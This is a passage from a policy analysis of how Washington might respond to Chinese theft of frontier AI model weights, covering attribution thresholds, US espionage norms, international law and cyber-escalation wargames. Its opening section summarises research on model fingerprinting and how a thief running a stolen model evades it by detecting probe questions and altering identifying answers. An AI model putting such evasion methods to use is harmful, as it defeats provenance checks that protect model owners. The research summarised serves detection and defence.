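Other methods are designed to reduce such false matches. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that comparing weights can fail if the thief transforms them, and that comparing models' internal activity can make unrelated models look alike. Its method instead tracks how that activity changes from layer to layer, and it reliably separated related from unrelated models in several families.

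These methods need access to the inside of the suspect model. To prove that China had a stolen model, American spies might therefore have to steal a copy of it. If the thief had not altered the files, that copy would match the original exactly, and the spies wouldn't need a fingerprint. Fingerprinting is more useful when a company has modified a stolen model and released the result.

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, an investigator has to judge from its answers whether it is a copy. An owner can train its model to give an odd reply to a secret question, or search for questions that only that model answers in a certain way. In 2024, Chinese developers found similar evidence in Llama3-V, a model that a student team at Stanford later withdrew. It could read rare ancient characters from the developers' unpublished training data, and it made the same mistakes as their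 model.

A determined thief can usually defeat such tests. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a hostile company that had the weights and sold access to the model, and tried to evade ten fingerprinting schemes. Every fingerprint question failed for eight of the schemes, 94 per cent failed for the ninth and 65 per cent for the tenth, while the model remained useful to ordinary customers. The attacks worked by recognising suspicious questions or by altering the answers that would have identified the model.

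*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports better results for a scheme that was not among the ten. Nearly all the suspect models remained detectable when attackers knew only roughly how the method worked, though attackers who knew the secret questions and expected answers could escape detection completely. The scheme creates its questions with a technique that three of the ten also used, and Nasery and colleagues found all three vulnerable to a filter that rejects unnatural-looking questions.

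Much of this research uses small models. *EverTracer* (2025), a paper on stolen models, tested its fingerprinting method on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, far fewer than a frontier model has. The method works only if the owner adds the fingerprint before the theft.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already made a public claim of this kind. He is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Washington’s anti-China tech strategy is built on a dangerous illusion* as saying that the United States was finding American "watermarks" deep inside Chinese models. Even if he is right, that would not necessarily show that anyone had stolen weights, because some watermarks in a model's answers also leave traces in other models trained on those answers.

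### How sure does a government need to be?

The answer depends on what the government plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *B* the net benefit of punishing the guilty and *C* the harm from punishing the innocent. *B* accounts for the downsides of the punishment itself, such as lost trade or retaliation. *C* includes the harm to the innocent party and any retaliation by it. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that false accusations can also add to lasting hostility between governments.

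If doing nothing counts as zero, punishment gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth doing only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Response | Kind of theft | *B* | *C* | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Ordinary | 2 | 1 | More than 33% |
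| Sanction | Decisive loss | 6 | 1 | More than 14% |
| Military strike | Ordinary | Below 0 | 200 | No probability is high enough |
| Military strike | Decisive loss | 50 | 200 | More than 80% |

The third row fits the historical record. The harm from a war over a turbine design would far exceed the design's value, so Washington would not have used force even if it had been certain who was responsible. For a decisive loss, *B* is much larger, and a strike becomes conceivable. But striking an innocent country does far more harm than sanctioning one, so the government would need much better evidence.

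The right value of *p* also depends on whom the government wants to punish. Suppose investigators are 95 per cent sure that a theft happened. If so, they are 90 per cent sure that a particular Chinese company was responsible, and if the company did it, they are 70 per cent sure that the state directed it. The probability that the company is guilty is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, which is more than enough to sanction it. The probability that the state directed the theft is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 60 per cent. Because a strike on Chinese territory is an attack on the Chinese state, the relevant probability for a strike is 60 per cent, well short of 80.

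Fear could close that gap without any new evidence. If officials judged the theft three times as dangerous and raised *B* to 150, the threshold would drop to 57 per cent. Officials following the rule would then strike despite a two-in-five chance that Beijing had not ordered the theft. If they also accounted for China's nuclear weapons by raising *C* to 1,000, the threshold would rise to 87 per cent. The result depends heavily on two quantities that nobody can measure, so the rule is better for exposing a bad argument than for deciding whether to strike.

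Public proof affects the calculation indirectly. Secret evidence can make officials just as sure, but allies are less likely to join in sanctions they can't justify to their own voters, which lowers *B*. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* points out that a state claiming self-defence has to meet legal as well as technical demands for attribution.

Rid and Buchanan expect governments to investigate harder when more is at stake, so *p* would probably rise faster after the theft of a frontier model than it did after the theft of a turbine design. They also warn that good attribution takes time, and *B* falls as the stolen model ages. Suppose four months of work raised *p* from 60 to 90 per cent, but by then the model was nearly out of date and the benefit of a strike had fallen from 50 to 10. The threshold would have risen to 95 per cent, so the government would still be too unsure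 to strike, as it was at the start.

The thief can also try to keep *p* low, and a third country that wanted a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could plant evidence. Edwards and three co-authors (2017) point out that many of the usual clues can be forged. They built a fuller model that includes the strategic side of blame and found that under some conditions a victim does better to tolerate an attack.

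These doubts are less of an obstacle to covert sabotage of the stolen files than to a sanction or a strike. To corrupt the files, American hackers would first have to find them on a Chinese computer, which would show that the theft had happened and who now had the copy. They still might not know whether Beijing had ordered the theft, but that would matter less because they would be acting against the stolen copy itself.

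## Did America's own spying weaken its case for a stronger response?

The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, and some of that money paid for breaking into foreign computers. American officials therefore had to explain why China deserved punishment for something their own agencies did routinely. They answered that any country could spy for its national security but should not spy to enrich its companies.

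### Where Washington drew the line

The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed them to collect the same secrets to protect the security of the United States or its allies. A directive from the White House (2014) had already made the same exception.

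So whether the United States considers a theft acceptable depends on why the agency steals and who benefits, and the victim can be a private company in either case. As Goldsmith explained in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (2014), the National Security Agency (NSA) may not steal Airbus's files to help Boeing, but it may steal them to study the French economy or prepare for trade talks, as long as no American company gets them.

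In September 2015 Xi Jinping appeared to accept a version of this rule in the pledge with Obama. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records the wording on "competitive advantages", which leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to an employee who copies files at work, as Linwei Ding did at Google.
- It covers only support that a government gives knowingly, so Beijing can say that it knew nothing about a particular hacker.
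- It covers only theft meant to help business, so either country can still steal a design for its air force.

Four days later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee, which published the hearing as *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016). He did not believe the two countries had agreed "to stop spying on each other". Yet he described the pledge as covering theft that helped China's defence industries. Companies build fighter aircraft, so one stolen drawing can help both a manufacturer and an air force. The pledge gives no way to decide which purpose counts.

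### The Snowden documents

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret files. One slide listed Petrobras, Brazil's mostly state-owned oil company, as a target alongside Google, the French foreign ministry and the SWIFT network that banks use for international transfers. *NSA accused of spying on Brazilian oil company Petrobras* (Watts, 2013) noted that the Brazilian television programme that broke the story did not say when the spying took place or what the agency had taken. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replied that American agencies collected economic information for purposes such as early warning of financial crises, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies.

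The files on Huawei, which newspapers reported in March 2014, describe something closer to the theft of AI weights. By 2010 the NSA had broken into servers at the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. It read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and took the source code of some products, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks*. Companies closely guard source code, the text that programmers write to make software. The agency wanted to learn whether Beijing could spy through Huawei's equipment and to use that equipment for its own spying.

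The United States had therefore taken some of a private Chinese company's most valuable secrets, though there was no sign that it had passed them to an American competitor. Two months after the story came out, the Justice Department charged the five Chinese officers.

### China's objections and the American reply

Beijing immediately used the Snowden files against the United States. China's defence ministry accused the United States of "hypocrisy and double standards", Business Recorder reported. Chinese officials also said that attacks from America had taken control of more than a million computers in China within a couple of months, according to WGBH's *In China, Anger at U.S. Hacking Charges and Claims of Hypocrisy* (2014).

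Chinese officials have rejected the American distinction in two ways. In private talks, they argued that building up the economy was itself a matter of national security. James Lewis quotes one Chinese officer in CSIS's *DOJ to Charge Chinese Army Hacked U.S. Firms* as saying that "in China, the line is not as clear". In public, Xi took almost the opposite position, saying days before the 2015 pledge that commercial theft and the hacking of government networks were both crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015).

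The two arguments can't both be right, since the first would excuse commercial espionage and the second would condemn all hacking, but both treat the two kinds of spying alike. Beijing has kept up the complaint since. In March 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry answered new American charges by pointing to two alleged American attacks on Chinese high-tech companies (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals*, 2025).

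Jack Goldsmith, the former Justice Department lawyer who later judged the indictments a failure, at first called the Huawei story a "devastating" rebuttal of American complaints, as Schneier (2014) quotes in *NSA Hacks Huawei*. By May 2014 he thought "hypocrisy" might be the wrong word, because a country that follows its own rule is not a hypocrite, even if the rule is convenient.

But Goldsmith could find no basis for the rule in law. Nearly all hacking from abroad breaks the law of the country where the computers are, whatever the hacker's purpose. He thought the United States had drawn the line to suit itself, since it had a great deal of intellectual property to lose and very good spies. *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (Goldsmith, 2015) quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who said that American companies mostly had no need to steal foreign technology.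 American industry still gained from spying in general. A 1996 report cited the NSA's own estimate that its work had brought industry tens of billions of dollars over several years.

Goldsmith complained that he had never heard an explanation of the rule that would persuade anyone outside the United States. He did not mind that the rule was self-serving, since countries promote such rules all the time.

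Lewis replied by asking why nobody had leaked proof if the NSA had been stealing paint formulas or shale-gas technology for American firms. That is a reasonable question after such a large leak, though Snowden did not have every American secret. Lewis also pointed out that Washington had been frank with Beijing for years, accepting that both countries would spy for national security and asking China to give up only commercial spying.

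Some of the SolarWorld files covered by the 2014 indictment concerned the company's trade case, and the United States also spies on trade disputes, as Emptywheel's *The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015) objected. The privacy scholar Peter Swire defended the charges in IAPP's *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and Why Economic Espionage Is Different*, stressing that the hackers had allegedly also taken SolarWorld's cash-flow projections, which would show Chinese competitors how long they had to keep prices low to drive it out of the market. Taking the cash-flow data is a clear example of the spying Washington says it never does, but taking the legal papers is not.

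### The theft of the personnel records

The best evidence of how Washington treats national-security espionage is the hack of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, although it was not a theft of technology. The first intruders took manuals describing OPM's systems in November 2013, and by mid-2014 hackers were active on the network that held security-clearance forms, according to IAPP's *Federal CIO Backs OPM Director, DHS Clarifies Breach Timeline in OPM Hack*. They seem to have got in with a contractor's log-in details. OPM detected hackers in its networks in April 2015.

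The theft exposed data on more than 22 million people. One system held Social Security numbers and job evaluations. The other held the 127-page clearance forms, which cover an applicant's health, money, relationships and past, and name relatives and friends. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. A foreign spy agency could use this data to find Americans working under cover, or to choose people to blackmail or recruit. Clapper was deeply worried about that, although officials had seen no sign of it by September 2015, according to Associated Press' *Intelligence chief* (2015).

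In June, Clapper called China the leading suspect in the OPM breach and added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He said American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance, Federal News Network reports in *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said he would have done the same "in a heartbeat" and would not have needed the White House's permission.

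Hayden's remark comes from a *Washington Post* report that SBS ran as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, the fullest account of why the administration held back. Officials wanted to protect their evidence, and they also regarded the government's own files as a traditional target for spies. One official worried about how China would answer an indictment, asking, "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?"

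Other reports add further reasons:

- Washington was trying to persuade China to accept the line between the two kinds of spying, and punishing the traditional kind would have undercut that effort, according to The Diplomat's *How the US Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace* (2015).
- China was taking part in the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme that July, and Xi was due in Washington in September, according to The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack*.
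- China was America's second-largest trading partner, a consideration that a China-watcher raised in WGBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015).

Emptywheel, a national security blog, thought most of the official reasons were excuses. The government had blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014 without publishing much proof, so it could have done the same to China. The blog suspected that Washington avoids retaliating against countries strong enough to hit back, and that the stolen files gave Beijing leverage over American officials. The second suspicion is a guess, but it fits Clapper's fear of blackmail.

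Officials considered other options. One official suggested imposing sanctions for a different stated reason and telling Beijing privately that the OPM breach was part of the reason. But the administration apparently did not retaliate directly or try to corrupt or destroy the stolen data. OPM is a rare case in which reporters looked specifically for such sabotage and found no sign of it.

Clapper gave the same explanation much later, in January 2017, when he had two weeks left in office. He told senators that the theft was espionage rather than an attack, and that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. "We did not retaliate," he said, just as other countries had not retaliated for American espionage, according to C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017). He had little left to negotiate by then, so he probably meant it, though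 it was also a more comfortable answer than saying that China was too strong to punish.

### Stolen fighters and the glass house

Clapper had used the same saying about stolen technology at a Senate hearing in September 2015. Joe Manchin said that two new Chinese fighters closely resembled the F-22 and F-35, and asked why the United States had not taken hard action. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said officials were working through their options. Clapper then pointed out that the United States practised cyber espionage too ("we're not bad at it") and should remember the saying about glass houses. John McCain, the committee's chairman, asked whether that made it acceptable for China to steal fighter secrets, and called the answer "astounding". Clapper said he had not called the theft a good thing.

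This exchange is the most direct evidence that America's own spying limited its response to technology theft. That spying explains the mild response to the theft of the fighter designs, which diffuse harm could not explain. But it doesn't explain the response to the theft of the turbine software, because the US government insists that it does not steal for companies. If its own spying had been the only obstacle, it could have responded harshly to commercial theft.

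Not everyone in government shared Clapper's view. At the same hearing, Work called the OPM theft more than "espionage of convenience" and a threat to national security. Obama had called commercial hacking "an act of aggression that has to stop". So officials condemned the theft of business secrets more harshly than the theft of files that could expose American spies. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, thought that was a mistake. He noted that during the Cold War governments had arrested or expelled each other's spies, whereas a hacker working from China risked nothing.

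Washington still punished some national-security espionage, prosecuting Su Bin and imposing sanctions over the telephone-network break-ins. But America's own spying seems to have limited how far Washington would go and made it less willing to blame Beijing openly.

### What international law allows

International law has traditionally left peacetime spying unregulated, and no treaty bans it. Almost every country spies abroad while making it a crime for foreigners to spy within its borders.

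Trade law doesn't help much either. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets inside their own territory, but the rules generally don't cover what a member does elsewhere, as the American Society of International Law points out. The United States can still prosecute thieves under its own law, as it did with Ding.

If a government wants to do more than prosecute, what it may do depends on what has been done to it.

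| Legal basis | What it permits | What must come first | Would the theft of weights be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, refusing visas and most sanctions | Nothing | Yes, since no violation is needed |
| Countermeasure | An otherwise unlawful act short of force, such as disabling a server | An unlawful act by the other state | Only if the theft itself was unlawful |
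| Necessity | An otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest | A grave and imminent danger | Perhaps, but the conditions are very strict |
| Self-defence | Military force | An armed attack | Almost certainly not |

A countermeasure must be proportionate and must aim to make the other state stop or repair the harm, not merely to punish it. The victim should normally ask the other state to stop first, but that would alert a thief, who could then make more copies. There is a good argument that wiping a stolen file repairs the harm, since a thief who wanted to make amends would have to delete it. But this argument applies only if the theft broke international law.

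The best-known guide to that question is the nonbinding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre in Estonia. Under its rule on espionage, peacetime cyber spying does not in itself violate international law, but the method used may. For example, if hackers damage a power station while copying its files, the damage can be unlawful even though the copying is not.

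Most of the experts thought that copying data from abroad was lawful however serious the consequences. A few argued that a sufficiently damaging theft, such as that of nuclear launch codes, could violate the victim state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. Most of the experts also thought that a spy who enters another country and copies files there, say with a memory stick, violates its sovereignty. It might therefore be lawful to copy a set of AI weights over the internet from abroad but unlawful to send an agent into the building to copy them.

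Some governments go further than the dissenting experts. France said in 2019 that another state's unauthorised penetration of French computer systems may violate French sovereignty, and the African Union adopted a similar view of unauthorised access in 2024. The legal scholar Russell Buchan argues in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018) that spying by remote access breaches the target state's sovereignty.

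The United States has taken nearly the opposite view. In a 2021 submission to the United Nations, it held that remote operations on computers in another country do not automatically violate international law. That position protects the NSA, but it also makes it difficult for Washington to call a Chinese theft unlawful and respond with a countermeasure. It leaves more room for a quiet reply, because American hackers who altered one stolen file might not need to justify it as a countermeasure. The *Tallinn* experts could not agree on whether deleting data violates sovereignty when the computer keeps working normally.

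Self-defence would be much harder to justify. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits it after an armed attack, and the *Tallinn Manual* concludes that collecting intelligence or stealing data is not one. A theft that kills nobody and breaks nothing would be a very weak legal basis for a missile strike, even if the stolen model later proved dangerous. If China used the model to shut down American power stations, that attack, rather than the theft, could give the United States a case for self-defence.

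### Would stolen weights count as ordinary espionage?

To justify more than sanctions over stolen weights, a president would have to argue that the weights mattered to national security. But American rules let the NSA steal for the same reason. If a Chinese laboratory had secretly trained a model that could break American codes, American agencies could have tried to take it under the 2022 order, which listed protection against foreign cyber threats among the legitimate purposes of electronic spying. There is no public evidence that they have ever stolen a Chinese model's weights, though they took Huawei's source code for similar reasons.

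The more strategic a model is, the more its theft looks like the spying that Washington accepts. The 2015 pledge creates the same problem. If China's intelligence service kept a stolen model to break into foreign networks, the pledge would not cover it. If the service gave the model to a Chinese AI company to sell, that would be the commercial espionage China promised to give up. Washington would therefore have a stronger complaint about the company's use, which might cost American firms billions, than about the intelligence service's use, which is more dangerous because it is more likely to alter the balance of power.

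Commercial and intelligence uses of stolen AI weights would also be hard to separate. The same weights can be used to write advertising copy and to look for software flaws, and a Chinese agency might need a company's chips to run them.

For these reasons, America's own spying might limit its response to stolen weights more than it limited its response to stolen turbine technology. If Washington declared that stealing an important model justified sabotage, China could use the same argument after the next American break-in at a Chinese laboratory. Washington would worry about this more if it wanted to steal more itself. For now it has less reason to steal weights than China does, because American models are ahead and many of the best Chinese ones are free to download.

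If Goldsmith is right that Washington drew the old line to suit a country with a lot of intellectual property, it could draw a new one to suit the country with the most valuable weights, and declare frontier models off limits to all spies. Beijing would have little reason to agree while its own models were behind. Washington would also need to propose the rule before any theft, because a rule announced afterward would look like an excuse for retaliation.

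There are three replies to the idea that a country that spies must tolerate the theft of its best AI model. The first is that scale matters. Lewis wrote that spying has unwritten rules, including one against overdoing it, which he thought the United States had itself broken. During the OPM affair, the *New York Times* reported that officials found the theft "so vast in scope and ambition" that the usual practices did not apply, as quoted in Common Dreams' *China's Cyberspying Scale No One Imagined if You Pretend NSA Doesn't Exist* (2015). Clingendael's *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach* likewise describes officials who thought retaliation was necessary. But no open retaliation followed, which counts against this argument.

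A later case better supports the idea that scale can lead a government to punish spying. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly over a break-in through software from the company SolarWinds. The hackers had used it mostly for ordinary espionage, but American officials objected to the number of networks exposed and the cleanup costs for private companies. Even then, Washington relied on expulsions and sanctions. A theft of AI weights would differ in scale, because it might involve one victim and one set of files but have vast consequences.

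Another reply is that AI developers are private companies, whereas OPM was part of the government. This difference probably matters to voters, who may think a company is a less legitimate target for spies than a government agency. But it is weak as a principle, because Huawei says it is a private company too, and the NSA broke into it anyway. The American rule depends on who receives the stolen secret, so the victim's status matters little.

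The most persuasive reply is that governments set weak norms aside when enough is at stake. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, although it had plenty of its own spies in the United States. Clapper himself treated tolerating espionage as a policy that a government could change. Obama also left room for a change. A decisive loss would have passed the point he described in September 2015, when, according to Lawfare, he said of Chinese hacking, "There comes a point at which we consider this a core national security threat."

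The NSA's past theft from Huawei probably would not stop a president in that position from responding. The history of American spying would matter more when the president asked allies for support. The NSA had monitored the communications of Germany's and Brazil's leaders. Both countries would remember that, and they might join in sanctions but refuse to call a theft of data an act of war.

Covert sabotage would need no such support. Spy agencies have long tried to spoil what their rivals steal, so corrupting a stolen model would fit espionage practice better than bombing a data centre would. But the Obama administration apparently did not even try to corrupt the stolen personnel files, and embarrassment about American spying is unlikely to be the whole reason. In 2017 Clapper gave senators another reason when he said that a government that retaliates in cyberspace cannot know how the other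 side will respond.

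## Did fear of escalation rule out sabotage and force?

Clapper also told the senators in 2017 to expect retaliation that "may not be as surgical", according to Urgent Communications' *Intelligence leaders outline challenges associated with responding to foreign cyberthreats*. If American hackers wiped one Chinese laboratory's files, for example, Chinese hackers might shut down a port. Washington would then have to accept the damage or retaliate again, and the exchange could soon do far more harm than the original theft.

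### From a stolen file to a war

Officials who feared escalation had in mind a chain of events that would start with Chinese retaliation. If leaders in Beijing discovered an act of sabotage, they would want to punish it and avoid looking weak, and they could choose a target unrelated to AI.

China would have plenty of targets if it retaliated. In September 2015 Clapper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that heavy dependence on the internet left nearly all American networks "perpetually at risk". Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has since spent years getting into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. US officials believe it wants to be able to disrupt them in a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva,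 and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan.

Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes how members of Congress played through such a crisis in July 2026. In the scenario, suspected Chinese hackers attacked ports, freight railways and airports that American forces would need, and left hidden access in other networks for later use. The players had to choose which networks to defend first and guess whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse.

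China is also vulnerable to cyberattacks. Hundreds of millions of people there pay for almost everything by phone, so its leaders would have reasons to end an exchange early. But American officials probably know more about their own country's weaknesses than about China's.

Each side might also misread the other's limits. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that a government that finds an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder is spying, sending a warning or preparing an attack. American hackers looking for a stolen model might enter a network that also served the Chinese military, and the officers who found them would have to guess why they were there.

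Finally, both countries have nuclear weapons, so the worst possible outcome of escalation was nuclear war, however unlikely. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024, and the United States has several thousand.

### What officials said they feared

American rules on cyber operations treated retaliation as a serious risk. A secret directive that Obama signed in October 2012, which Snowden later leaked, required the president's approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences". These included serious retaliation against the United States, deaths, and major damage to property.

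The same fear came up in 2015 over the stolen personnel records. Sanger reported in *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking* that the administration had decided to respond but was struggling to find a way to do so without setting off an escalating cyber conflict.

The most detailed account of such a discussion concerns Russia. In 2016, while Russian hackers were interfering in the American presidential election, White House officials considered retaliating in cyberspace. One participant later said the Russians "could do more to damage us" in an exchange of cyberattacks. Clapper worried that Moscow might shut down the electrical grid, where Russian hackers had already planted malicious software. Healey concludes in *Not The Cyber Deterrence the United States Wants* that the United States had been deterred after years of trying to deter others.

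Obama also held back sanctions before the election because Russia might respond by hacking the vote count, according to an adviser's memoir that Healey cites. After the election, Washington punished Russia, partly by expelling 35 diplomats. So fear of escalation can delay sanctions as well as sabotage, and it doesn't by itself explain why Washington eventually used sanctions but not sabotage.

Some officials thought doing nothing was also dangerous. In 2015 Clapper and Michael Rogers, the head of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, suggested that attacks would get worse until the United States found a way to respond. McCain said at the 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (2019), that an "appearance of weakness" had provoked America's adversaries.

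Fear of escalation did not stop every operation against a nuclear power, either. The *Washington Post* reported that Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. In June 2019 it emerged that the United States had put malware in Russia's power grid as a deterrent, according to Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019).

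Cyber Command reportedly carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Yet Defense One's *The US Needs to Impose Costs on China for Its Economic Warfare* found no public reporting of Pentagon operations against Chinese cyber theft. If Washington was willing to disrupt Russian hackers to protect an election, fear of a nuclear-armed opponent can't be the whole reason it apparently left Chinese thieves alone. Officials probably also thought that protecting one company's designs justified less risk than protecting an election.

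### What experiments and wargames found

Nobody can run a real crisis between two nuclear powers as an experiment, so researchers ask people to imagine one. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had almost 1,100 Americans, whom they found through an online labour market, read about an attack on vital American infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the damage also varied. Kreps and Schneider published the study in 2019 and summarised the results in Good Authority. When the attack killed thousands of people, support for retaliatory airstrikes was:

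- 42 per cent after a cyberattack
- 55 per cent after a conventional attack
- 62 per cent after a nuclear attack

Americans were therefore less eager to use force after a cyberattack, even when the death toll was similar. That would give a president some room to avoid escalation, although 42 per cent is still a large share. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands.

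Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans supported retaliation in kind against cyberattacks but were willing to go further as deaths and economic losses increased. In Sukin's study of military strikes, Americans preferred cyberattacks to conventional attacks even when both were expected to be equally effective and kill the same number of civilians.

Having a cyber option may make people less likely to choose military force. Jensen and Valeriano analysed 2,993 survey responses from adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two invented nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. Among Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. The share who wanted to escalate was 9.9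 per cent among Americans, 15.8 per cent among Russians and 5.5 per cent among Israelis.

Officials and experts have also been cautious in longer games. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 American players. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They repeatedly said that they feared escalation and that cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war".

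That explanation doesn't quite fit what the players did, because they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack. They also never retaliated for the cyberattacks they suffered, even though some were enormous and the organisers had told them who was responsible. Schneider suggests that players may have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber weapons, or that hacking doesn't frighten people the way bombs do. Restraint also depended partly on who was in charge. In the remaining game, a leader who liked taking risks used cyberattacks early and followed them with a large conventional offensive.

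Later games showed how a powerful cyber weapon can weaken that restraint. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equal rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably disable the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that the rival had such a weapon, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

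In the milder scenario, 60 per cent of players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. In the more severe scenario, where the rival invaded, 21 per cent of teams with the cyber weapon and no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams with both. No team without the cyber weapon did. The researchers had deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be. Still, the result suggests that vulnerable American networks would encourage caution, while confidence in American hackers, or in AI models that help them, could undermine it.

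Booth and Reddie's newer game, *Tantalus*, tested whether threats work. Players planned a move, saw any threats from the others, and could then change their plan. In 394 games with 1,090 players, a threat was as likely to make players abandon a cyber operation as a physical attack. Threats to retaliate in cyberspace worked less well than nuclear threats. But players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyber operation, and Booth and Reddie think these players had resigned themselves to being hacked. If American officials have done the same, some of the country's restraint comes from resignation rather than fear of escalation.

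### Do cyber operations escalate in practice?

Lonergan and Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down and let them choose not to respond, because they haven't been publicly humiliated. A spy agency that carries out a destructive attack may also lose access it would rather keep. The main exception involves computers linked to weapons. If hackers got into a system that controlled a country's nuclear forces, that country might think it was about to lose them and act first.

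Officials may have exaggerated the danger. A scholar interviewed in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) complains that comparisons with Pearl Harbor and the 11 September 2001 attacks have drawn attention to unlikely or worst-case events.

But governments may have avoided the most dangerous operations because they feared escalation, in which case the lack of escalation so far is weak evidence of what those operations would have caused. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Valeriano and Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, agreed that cyber operations had not escalated so far but warned that the looser American rules of the first Trump administration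 made escalation more likely.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that the danger of hacking depends on the political situation. In calm periods, hacking can ease tensions by giving rivals a way to compete without violence. In tense periods, it can start a crisis, provoke a reply with conventional weapons, or tempt each side to strike first. Sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would therefore be much riskier during a blockade of Taiwan than in an ordinary year.

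### Fear or a settled pattern?

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, see the restraint as part of a settled pattern. Lonergan (2022) explains their theory that rivals are in "constant contact" online, so they compete all the time instead of waiting for a crisis. As they respond to each other, rivals gradually reach a shared understanding of what is acceptable, which Fischerkeller calls "agreed competition". This understanding allows spying and theft but not attacks as damaging as an act of war. On this view, Washington did not bomb Chinese hackers for much the same reason that it doesn't bomb foreign spies.

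In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett say they think the United States has lost ground by concentrating on deterrence, and they want it to disrupt hostile hackers continuously while staying below the level of war. Their theory can explain why Washington did not use force, but it explains less well why there is no sign of small-scale sabotage against Chinese thieves.

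The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | If fear was the main restraint | If the pattern was settled | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to weaker opponents | Much harsher than to strong ones | Similar for similar acts | Players in the Naval War College games held back whatever the opponent's strength |
| Private discussions | Officials plan sabotage, then drop it because of the likely reply | Officials seldom consider it | They considered and dropped cyberattacks on Russia in 2016 |
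| American exposure | Washington takes more risks only when its networks are safer | Exposure makes little difference | Washington loosened its rules in 2018 while its networks were still exposed |
| Small operations against nuclear powers | Rare | Common, and rivals tolerate them | Several against Russia, with no known spiral |

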